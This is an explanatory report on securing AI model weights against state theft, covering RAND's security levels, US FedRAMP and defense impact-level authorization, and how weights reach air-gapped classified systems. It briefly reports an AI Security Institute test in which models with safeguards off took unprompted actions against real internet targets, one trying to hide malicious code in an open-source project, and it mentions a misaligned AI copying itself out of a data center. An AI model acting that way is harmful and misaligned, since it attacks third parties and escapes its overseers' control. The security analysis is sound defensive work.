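# Classified deployment, government accreditation and the security of AI model weights

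## Model weights, theft by states, and the argument from classified customers

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning system learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. In large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. Theft of the weights, especially by rival states' intelligence services, is therefore a distinct security problem.

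Some developers supply their models to US government agencies that handle classified information, which the government restricts to approved people for national security reasons. For this work, an official must formally authorize the computer system, which often has no internet connection, and the staff who work on it need security clearances. One could argue from these rules that classified customers push AI developers to protect their weights against states, and that this makes AI safer.

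### Why one stolen copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), describes the weights as the combined product of a model's costly inputs, which are computing power, training data and improvements in algorithms. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) expected single training runs to cost billions before long. A thief who takes the weights avoids these costs and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things. One is computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which a thief may be able to infer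 from the weights themselves.

A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. An incident at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shows how this differs from stolen access. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send queries to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document. If they had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from running the models.

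Developers keep copies of model weights in several places for training, experiments, internal use and serving customers. RAND warns that the weights remain open to theft if a less secure copy exists anywhere, however well the others are protected.

Theft matters for safety mainly because the safeguards either are not stolen with the weights or do not last long after the theft. Many are separate from the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and logs that reveal a pattern of abuse. A thief does not run these. ai.rud.is reports that two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with broader blocking classifiers, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5, the public model, would therefore also have Mythos 5.

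Other safeguards are built into the weights through extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that thieves can remove this training as well.

How much harm safeguards prevent depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and ran a single test challenge 122 times, with the normal safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos 5 switched off. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet on their own initiative, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case,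 a model tried to hide malicious code in an open-source software project. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model in the same unguarded state and could direct it to take such actions.

The other harm is competitive, because a state or company that steals weights gets a model that a rival paid to develop. Thiergart considers this a real loss, but a smaller one than losing control over who uses the model and for what. Stolen weights also don't give the thief the knowledge needed to train the next model. That knowledge lies in what Thiergart calls algorithmic secrets, which may amount to a few lines of code and are harder to guard than weights. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because they are easier to protect. They take up terabytes and few people ever need to read them in full, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy.

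RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six China-based AI firms had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a firm sends another firm's model many queries and trains its own model on the answers, so that it imitates the original without the firm taking the original's weights.

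None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights by a state, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attackers also usually stay hidden for years.

### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the vocabulary of the 2024 RAND study, which is based on interviews with about thirty experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are common hacking methods, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others are espionage methods, such as bribing staff, placing a candidate in a job, reading the faint signals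 that electronic equipment gives off, and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as using a USB cable that cost $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Next, the researchers sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. For each grade, experts scored each vector from 1 to 5, according to how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three lower grades and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company can ignore those eight if it is worried only about criminals and not about states.

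The five security levels follow from the scores. Each level corresponds to one grade of attacker. A defense against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that vector, and into every level above it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure that is new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
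| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Authorized users reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
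| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The weight store sits on a completely isolated network |

The SL4 measure works because weights are so large. If the hardware limits output to one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes takes about 23 days, and a security team has that long to notice. A software limit would not be enough at SL4, because RAND assumes that a state can break the software. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

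States appear in both of the top rows, which differ in how much a state wants the target. OC4 covers operations that a top cyber power can carry out more than a hundred times a year. OC5 covers the few it prioritizes, with teams that tailor their research to one victim. "State-grade security" can therefore mean security against either kind of operation. A developer at SL4 should withstand routine operations by a foreign intelligence service but might still lose its weights if that service made them a priority.

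RAND considers estimates of what an attack would cost a poor guide here. A criminal has to buy or discover an unknown software flaw, while a large intelligence service already has a stock of them and can reuse them. The higher security levels therefore rely on redundancy, so that one broken defense does not expose the weights. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

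In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. In its view, off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The study's isolation rule exempted copies in production use, because customers must be able to query them. Achieving SL5 would require more research and probably help from the national security community. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that set out to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years.

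The scale summarizes the judgment of experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents the lists as a rough calibration, not as a standard that anyone could comply with.

### Where developers stand in 2026

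Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart wrote that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, while a few were perhaps starting on SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her personal estimate, because the companies do not publish their levels.

The newest assessment became public on December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the security of both companies, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Another account of the FT report, *Anthropic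 and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026), also says "at or just below", but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3.

Anthropic disputed how the article described the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic had already said much the same about theft by states. Its August 2026 risk report says that its ASL-3 protections, named after its own scale of AI Safety Levels, aim to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, met that higher standard.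 SL3 on RAND's scale includes insider threats, so a rating at or slightly below SL3 fits this description well.

The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and consists of the reported reviews and Rosen's statement. For Google, Meta and xAI, the only public evidence is Anthropic's remark about the whole field, which is a competitor's judgment.

A company can have some advanced measures and still be at a modest security level, because under RAND's principle, strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including a limit on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for access to weights, and a rule that computers may run only approved programs. The bandwidth limit resembles the SL4 measure in the table, but such a limit counts toward SL4 only if hardware enforces it. The public version of the report redacts caveats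 on six of the ten controls.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons, which ai.rud.is describes as plausible for every developer. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies. AI is helping attackers faster than defenses are maturing. And as developers close off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, for instance by blocking distillation and checking customers' identities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

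Both companies are responding in part by recruiting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), published in November, describes their efforts against foreign spies. It quotes the head of Strider, a firm that tracks state-backed espionage, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more and that the government should require them to.

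### The argument in five premises

Classified work looks like one source of such a requirement. The government already has rules for keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services, and a developer that wants classified customers has to deal with those rules. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The rules for classified work demand state-grade security, meaning protection comparable to SL4 or SL5.
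2. Systems that meet the rules resist states in practice, insiders and spies included.
3. The rules cover the weights, and not only the government's own information, and they bind the developer, and not only the agency or contractor that runs the system.
4. The improvement reaches the development copies, the weights on the systems where the developer trains, tests and commercially serves its models.
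5. The result is good for safety once its costs and side effects count too.

If all five premises hold, classified customers make AI safer by making weights harder to steal. The fourth premise is necessary because weights are only as secure as their worst-guarded copy. A model on an isolated government network may be very hard to steal, but if the same weights also sit in a commercial data center at SL3, a foreign service can target that copy instead.

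This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Each person below has defended something close to one or two of its steps, usually while arguing for something else.

On the first premise, RAND includes government rules in its upper security levels. Its list for SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. Its list for SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category for highly sensitive intelligence. Each is one entry in a long list, so RAND treats the government's rules as only part of security against states.

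RAND and Belfield also come close to supporting the second premise. Both expect companies to need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach the highest security levels, which presupposes that those agencies know how to keep a capable state out, but neither claims that every authorized system does so.

Neuberger's call for a requirement bears only indirectly on the third premise. Arguing that the government should compel better security does not show that the rules for classified work already compel it, and procurement law could impose such a duty by other means.

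The closest match to the fourth premise is Thiergart's proposal to reward developers that reach SL4 or SL5, perhaps with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. A classified contract might serve as a similar reward. Thiergart wants the industry to reuse what the government already has and adapt it where possible, but she doubts that it can adopt the government's methods wholesale. She thinks that US clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies, that many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much.

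The fifth premise has the most explicit defenders. RAND argues that securing frontier models may serve the public as well as the companies' commercial interests. Thiergart adds that strong containment could also stop a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from copying itself out of the data center. She does not think containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she values the delay it would provide.

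## What federal and defense authorization requires and whose information it protects

Before a US agency can use a computer system, an official must formally accept the risk of doing so. This decision is called an authorization to operate, or ATO. Agencies need one for a public website as well as for a classified network, although the requirements increase with the sensitivity of the information. The first and third premises depend on how strict these requirements are, which systems they apply to, and whose secrets they are meant to protect.

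### The steps of an authorization

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed a process called the Risk Management Framework to help agencies comply with a federal law on information security. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to summarize its personnel files.

The agency first categorizes the information by estimating how much harm to its operations, its assets or individuals would follow if outsiders read the files (confidentiality), someone altered them (integrity) or staff could not reach them (availability). It rates the harm in each of these three cases as low, moderate or high.

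The ratings determine the baseline, a ready-made selection of safeguards, or "controls," from the catalog of more than a thousand in NIST's Special Publication 800-53. The agency adjusts the baseline to its circumstances, the system's operator puts the controls in place, and an assessor checks them. For commercial cloud services, the assessor is normally an accredited outside firm.

An authorizing official then reads the results and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining weaknesses. A system can pass with known flaws if a plan lists them and sets dates for fixing them. The decision is therefore a judgment about acceptable risk and does not guarantee security. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) authorizes cloud services for the US military. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) disclaims any warranty that following the agency's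 configuration rules will make a system completely secure.

Once the system is running, the operator monitors it and reports changes, and assessors return every year. DISA can revoke an authorization, but it calls this an extreme measure and commits to working with the provider first.

The defense department authorizes commercial cloud services in two steps. DISA first grants the service a provisional authorization, which means it is secure enough in principle to hold a given kind of defense information. The military office that wants to use the service must then obtain its own ATO. According to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an ATO covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology serving a particular mission. The same software therefore needs a new ATO when a different office uses it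 for a different purpose.

### One control in full

PE-3, Physical Access Control, is a typical entry in the NIST catalog. It requires the organization that runs a facility to check that people have permission to enter, control the entrances with guards or devices, log entries, escort visitors, and secure its keys and door codes. The text has blanks for details such as which entrances it covers and how often the codes must change. FedRAMP, the government-wide program for authorizing cloud services, and the Defense Department fill in some of them. Providers propose the rest, and assessors judge whether the proposals are good enough.

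Numbered enhancements make a control stricter. PE-3(1) adds a check at the room that holds the equipment, and PE-3(4) adds lockable casings. FedRAMP's Moderate baseline includes neither.

DISA's guide shows how PE-3 and PE-6, a related control on monitoring, apply to a commercial data center where military equipment stands in a space that the department treats as an extension of its own premises. The equipment must be in a separate cage or room, or at least in locked cabinets. An automated system that reads tokens or fingerprints admits only authorized people and records who enters, who leaves and any failed attempts. The building's owner monitors the space from outside with video cameras and an intrusion alarm. DISA "highly" recommends that the department also run its own cameras inside, but does not require it. An assessor can check these measures by inspecting the doors, reading the logs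 and questioning the guards.

### From FedRAMP Low to Secret

FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Its baselines follow the three ratings of harm. The control counts below come from the current fifth revision and include enhancements.

| FedRAMP baseline | Harm if security fails | Number of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 156 |
| Moderate | Serious | 323 |
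| High | Severe or catastrophic | 410 |

FedRAMP does not cover classified information. The defense department builds on FedRAMP with its own impact levels, which sort information by sensitivity and add rules about where a service may run and who may share its hardware. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA dropped levels 1 and 3 from an earlier scheme of six, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

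| Level | Information | Starting point | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and not very sensitive | FedRAMP Moderate | None beyond FedRAMP's; users connect over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | FedRAMP Moderate plus defense controls | Strong separation by software |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including that of national security systems | FedRAMP High plus defense controls | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
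| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus defense controls and a set for classified information | Dedicated, self-contained infrastructure in an approved facility |

The additions at IL5 and IL6 come largely from CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. National security systems are a legal category that includes all classified systems. Civilian agencies rate a system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then apply the baseline that matches the highest rating. CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings separate, so a system can have high requirements for confidentiality and lower ones for availability. IL5 and IL6 require the high grade for confidentiality and integrity, and leave the availability grade to the contract. The instruction also has overlays, which are extra sets of controls for particular kinds of information.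 Every IL6 service must meet the overlay for classified information.

IL6 differs from the lower levels more in its network, clearance and infrastructure requirements than in its list of controls. Users reach the service through SIPRNet, the department's separate network for Secret information, or through similarly approved circuits. The facility and staff need clearances. A provider without a cleared facility needs a contract before it can obtain an IL6 authorization, because only a contract can start the facility's clearance. DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, but it must run on its own infrastructure.

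For the first premise, this is a partial match: a service at IL5 or IL6 meets the FedRAMP High item on RAND's SL4 list.

### "IL7" and systems above Secret

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement does not define IL7. DISA's guide for providers stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies, as does its guide for the department's own users, *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025). A later edition, from December 2025, does not seem to have added a level. Knox Systems, a vendor of compliance services, cites that edition in *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), published in September, and still counts four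 impact levels.

News organizations described IL7 in three different ways. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) mentions only "highly restricted data", and the German broadcaster DW reported that both IL6 and IL7 go up to Secret. DW's description is hard to reconcile with DISA's, in which IL6 already covers Secret. IL7 most likely means Top Secret networks, but no public document found among the department's cloud rules defines it, and outsiders cannot look up what a company must do to reach it.

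For information classified above Secret, DISA refers customers to approved cloud services that the intelligence community offers. Intelligence agencies authorize their systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008. The directive makes the head of each agency responsible for accepting risk, directs agencies to use the NIST and CNSS standards, and encourages them to accept one another's assessments. A Top Secret authorization is therefore an official's decision to accept risk, as a FedRAMP authorization is, but the controls are stricter and a different official decides.

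### Faster approvals since 2025

FedRAMP had a reputation for slow reviews of long documents. In March 2025 it launched a new path, 20x, in which a provider supplies automated evidence that its service meets "key security indicators". FedRAMP also sped up the older path, Rev5. By September 2025 it had cleared the backlog and cut the final review to less than 30 days, according to FedRAMP (2025). It completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025. In the 20x pilots, it initially approved 12 of 26 submissions at the Low level and 8 of 14 at the Moderate level.

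The new path opened to the public in August 2026, under rules that FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) introduced in June. FedRAMP now officially calls authorizations "certifications", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes, and has renamed Low and Moderate as Class B and Class C. FedScoop reports that Rev5 will stay available until June 2027. Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 authorizations to end by the close of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026).

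It is easier to show that 20x is faster than to show that it is rigorous. The required controls seem to have hardly changed. Knox Systems describes the Class C list as the old Moderate baseline minus one control, CA-5, which covers plans for fixing known flaws. The evidence has changed more, since automated checks can show how a service is configured today instead of how someone described it months ago. That is a plausible improvement, but counts of approvals and review times do not show whether a 20x service is harder to break into.

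FedRAMP 20x has had little effect on classified work so far, because IL5 and IL6 build on FedRAMP High, which is not yet part of 20x. FedScoop reports that High would enter 20x only as a pilot, planned for between October 2026 and March 2027.

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced its own reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it presented as a way to defend systems in real time. The construct has five phases, from design to operation, and emphasizes automation, continuous monitoring and a smaller set of critical controls. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, it replaces the Risk Management Framework, which officials had vowed for months to "blow up". The DOD CIO's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, still includes the basic decision, an authorization to operate (ATO).

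Carroll, writing in August 2026, found that the ATO was still a major obstacle despite more than a decade of reforms. Her evidence is qualitative. She searched public and internal government repositories for data on approval times and found no benchmarks, so nobody can say how much the new rules have shortened them.

Her criticism of the quality of the reviews matters more for weight security. She writes that assessors rarely have deep knowledge of new commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the rules all at once. The result is "compliance theater rather than real security". She recommends that agencies require a short list of critical controls and then continuously test their own systems with automated AI "red teams" that attack as an enemy would. If she is right, a completed checklist is weak evidence that a system can resist a foreign intelligence service.

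### Which AI services have which authorization

An authorization may belong to the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, or a contractor that builds it into a larger system. This affects the third premise, because a developer has duties under an authorization it holds but may have few if it only supplies a model to someone else's authorized system.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer with its own FedRAMP authorization. In April 2026, it announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, the interface through which other programs query its models (OpenAI, 2026). The authorization covers particular versions of these products. To use the API under FedRAMP, customers must send their requests to a designated address, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

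Google both develops and hosts its models. DISA has granted its cloud business a provisional authorization at IL5, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok from Starshield AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three have cleared IL5. It is less clear who holds the IL5 authorizations for ChatGPT Mil and Grok, or whether xAI and Anthropic have FedRAMP authorizations in their own names.

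| Service | Authorization or use | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | FedRAMP 20x Moderate | OpenAI |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Google Cloud holds one at this level |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Unclear |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Unclear |
| Claude in Palantir's Maven | Classified networks, until 2026 | Probably not Anthropic, since Maven is Palantir's system |

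The May 2026 announcement about classified networks is evidence of agreements, not of finished systems. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. Several of the eight are cloud companies, whose authorizations can support other firms' models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its provisional authorization as reusable because it shortens the time a defense customer needs to authorize a system built on AWS. The software running on the host's cloud still needs its own assessment, but DISA lets it "inherit" the host's existing controls, such as the locks and cameras of PE-3.

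Claude ran on classified networks as part of Maven, a military intelligence system from the contractor Palantir. After Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. The dispute is still in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by September 2026, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Maven stayed in service when its model's developer changed, which suggests that the authorization belonged to Maven and did not depend on Anthropic.

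### Whose information the boundary protects

Every authorization has a boundary that defines which hardware, software and networks it covers. For a finished application such as a chatbot, DISA includes the application and everything that supports it. The boundary therefore contains the weights of the model the government uses, along with the government's documents.

The weights are inside the authorization boundary as equipment, but the rules were written to protect the agency's information. The agency categorizes that information, and the category determines the controls. A service that uses a model to summarize press releases can run at IL2, while one that uses the same model to summarize Secret reports must run at IL6, even though the weights are equally valuable to a thief in both cases.

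Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that the May agreements included open-source as well as proprietary providers. Developers of open models publish the weights, so the weights are not secret. A system that runs an open model on Secret information must still meet all the IL6 rules, because the government's documents are still secret.

DISA's guide sets detailed rules for the Defense Department's data, covering where it may be stored, who owns it, what a provider may do with it and how to encrypt it. It has no comparable rules for the vendor's trade secrets. FedRAMP's August 2025 criteria for prioritizing AI services likewise require separation and protection of customer data but do not mention theft of the vendor's model (FedRAMP, 2025).

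These requirements still protect model weights. Locked cages, network isolation and access logs protect the weights from theft just as they protect the government's documents, so weights on an IL6 system get nearly all the protection that the government's information gets. But this protection is a by-product of securing the government's information, and it covers the weights only inside the system's authorization boundary.

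One passage in the guide seems to extend that boundary to the developer itself. DISA counts the provider's organization, including its corporate network, policies and physical facilities, as part of the provider's boundary, because a service inherits the controls and remaining risks of the company behind it. This gives assessors a reason to look at company systems that the service relies on, so a developer that holds its own authorization could have to secure more than the service itself. The same reason doesn't apply to a training cluster with no connection to the government service. DISA also states that it grants a provisional authorization for a specific cloud service provider (CSP) service, "not the CSP itself".

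The link is weaker still for a developer that only supplies weights for another company's system. DISA applies its requirements to every cloud provider in the chain, so if one company's software runs in a second company's cloud in a third company's data center, all three must comply. A developer that runs part of the service is in this chain, but one that gives a contractor a model to install looks more like a software seller, and DISA leaves approval of software needed to run a cloud service to separate procedures.

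A developer also could not simply move its own work into the authorized environment. At IL5, the service must be physically separate from customers outside the federal government. Contractors may use it to operate government systems or fulfill their contracts, but the guide bars them from using it for general storage or internal corporate purposes. At IL6, the entire infrastructure must be separate from the provider's other infrastructure. These rules protect the government from other cloud customers, but they also keep the developer's commercial service and most of its research out of that environment.

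The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program does apply to contractors' own networks. It covers networks that hold certain government information, so, like the other rules, it focuses on protecting the government's information. In July 2026 the department suspended the program's second phase, which was due in November, and began a review of the whole program, according to *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026).

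### Models trained on classified data

The government's information is clearly separate from the vendor's weights as long as a model only reads classified documents, because it can answer questions about them without any change to its weights. Training on those documents makes the separation less clear, since it changes the weights and can leave traces of the data in them.

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The source was a US defense official who spoke on background, and the department did not comment. The official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. The magazine pointed out that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

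According to Engadget's summary of the report, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a data center cleared for classified projects and use copies of the companies' models. The Decoder's summary adds that the department would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and tests with unclassified data would come first.

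Weights trained on classified documents would probably be classified too. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, material inherits the classification of its source when someone restates classified information or generates it "in new form". Language models can memorize passages from their training data, and a skilled user can sometimes extract them. An official who could not rule out such extraction would have good reason to treat the whole weights file as classified at the level of the most sensitive document in the training set.

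In this case the third premise would hold for the weights, because they would contain the government's information. The agency would have to account for them when it categorized the system, and anyone who handled them would have to follow the rules for classified material. Keeping a copy on an ordinary company server would be a security violation even if nobody stole it.

This stronger protection would apply only to the military version. Training of this kind starts from a copy of an existing model, which provides most of the new version's capabilities. The developer would continue to sell the original and keep it on its own systems. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal the classified weights to get the Pentagon's secrets, but it could get a powerful model by stealing the original, whose classification would not have changed.

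Classification would also stop the improved weights from returning to the developer's commercial systems. FedRAMP's criteria for AI services set a milder rule, under which model information from training on a customer's data may not leave the customer's environment without permission. A developer could avoid keeping separate classified and commercial weights only by training its main model on classified data from the start. It would then have to protect every copy as classified and could not sell the model to the public.

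## How model weights are deployed on air-gapped and on-premise systems

A developer that supplies a classified system creates at least one more copy of its weights, usually on a machine the developer cannot access. Many of these machines are air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Some are in a cloud company's data center and others are at the customer's own site. The third premise depends partly on who handles this classified copy, because anyone who can read the files can also steal them.

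Customers mostly want air gaps to protect their own information. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), recommends air-gapped AI because cloud companies can see everything their clients ask. Its abstract cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT and laws on where data may be stored, but does not mention theft of the vendor's weights.

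### Carrying the weights in

The weights start on the developer's systems, where its staff, or an intruder with their access, could copy them. Some developers prepare a special version for the government. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced models that refuse less often when users give them classified material and work better with defense documents, certain languages and cybersecurity data. Anthropic builds and tests these models itself, so it has a copy of each one before any agency does.

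The best-documented transfer took place in May 2025 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, for installation on the lab's Venado supercomputer. Vox reports that Venado did not move to a secure network for weapons research until August, so the guards were presumably there to protect OpenAI's property rather than a government secret.

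A courier carrying drives of model weights could copy or lose them. Encrypting the drives removes most of this risk if the key travels separately, because a thief who has only the drives can't read the weights.

VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes two ways to load a new Gemini model onto an isolated server. The article relies on an interview with the head of Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells the server. The server can connect briefly to Google over a private line, which opens the air gap during the update. For customers who never allow an outside connection, Cirrascale removes the server, purges it and delivers another with the new model already installed.

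Either kind of transfer begins on a less isolated system, so an attacker can steal the weights without crossing the air gap if a copy is stored there. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the labs' classified networks are not immune to attack, and that the areas where staff prepare data and train models are often less restricted. It argues that attackers have more reason to target these areas as the labs strengthen their core systems.

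### Storage and serving

Inside the classified system, an administrator installs the files and loads the weights into the memory of the chips that run the model. The chips use the weights to compute every answer, so the memory normally holds them in readable form. Encrypting the disks protects the weights if someone removes a drive, but not from an administrator who can read the memory of a running machine. Whichever organization administers the servers, whether the cloud host, the integrator or the customer, can therefore usually copy the weights.

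Ordinary users, by contrast, only send and receive text. At Los Alamos, scientists use o3 from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. Users could in principle collect the model's answers and train an imitation model on them, but on a classified network they would also have to smuggle the answers out.

An air gap mainly makes it harder to get the weights out. A remote intruder cannot download several terabytes from a machine with no outside connection. A thief would need someone inside the facility, compromised equipment from a supplier, or a flaw in the procedures for moving data across the gap. Security therefore depends more on the people who have access.

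### Updates and removal

Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from government work produced the most detailed public account of what happens after a model is delivered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), neither side disputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and can't access, change or shut down the model once it is in place.

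The model also does not change through use. Developers cannot patch it like ordinary software, so an update means training a new model that replaces the old one completely. Before each replacement goes into use, cloud providers and the department test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) adds that Anthropic can deliver an update only if both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon, approve.

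Each update repeats the risks of the first transfer and leaves an old set of weights that someone must erase. A developer without access can't check that they were erased. In March 2026, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Anthropic had no technical way to check whether a copy of the weights remained on a backup drive.

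In court, the government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. It later argued only that the company might deliver a deliberately corrupted update. The department's main defense against a corrupted update is testing before installation, but testing doesn't protect against theft, since someone can copy an uncorrupted model.

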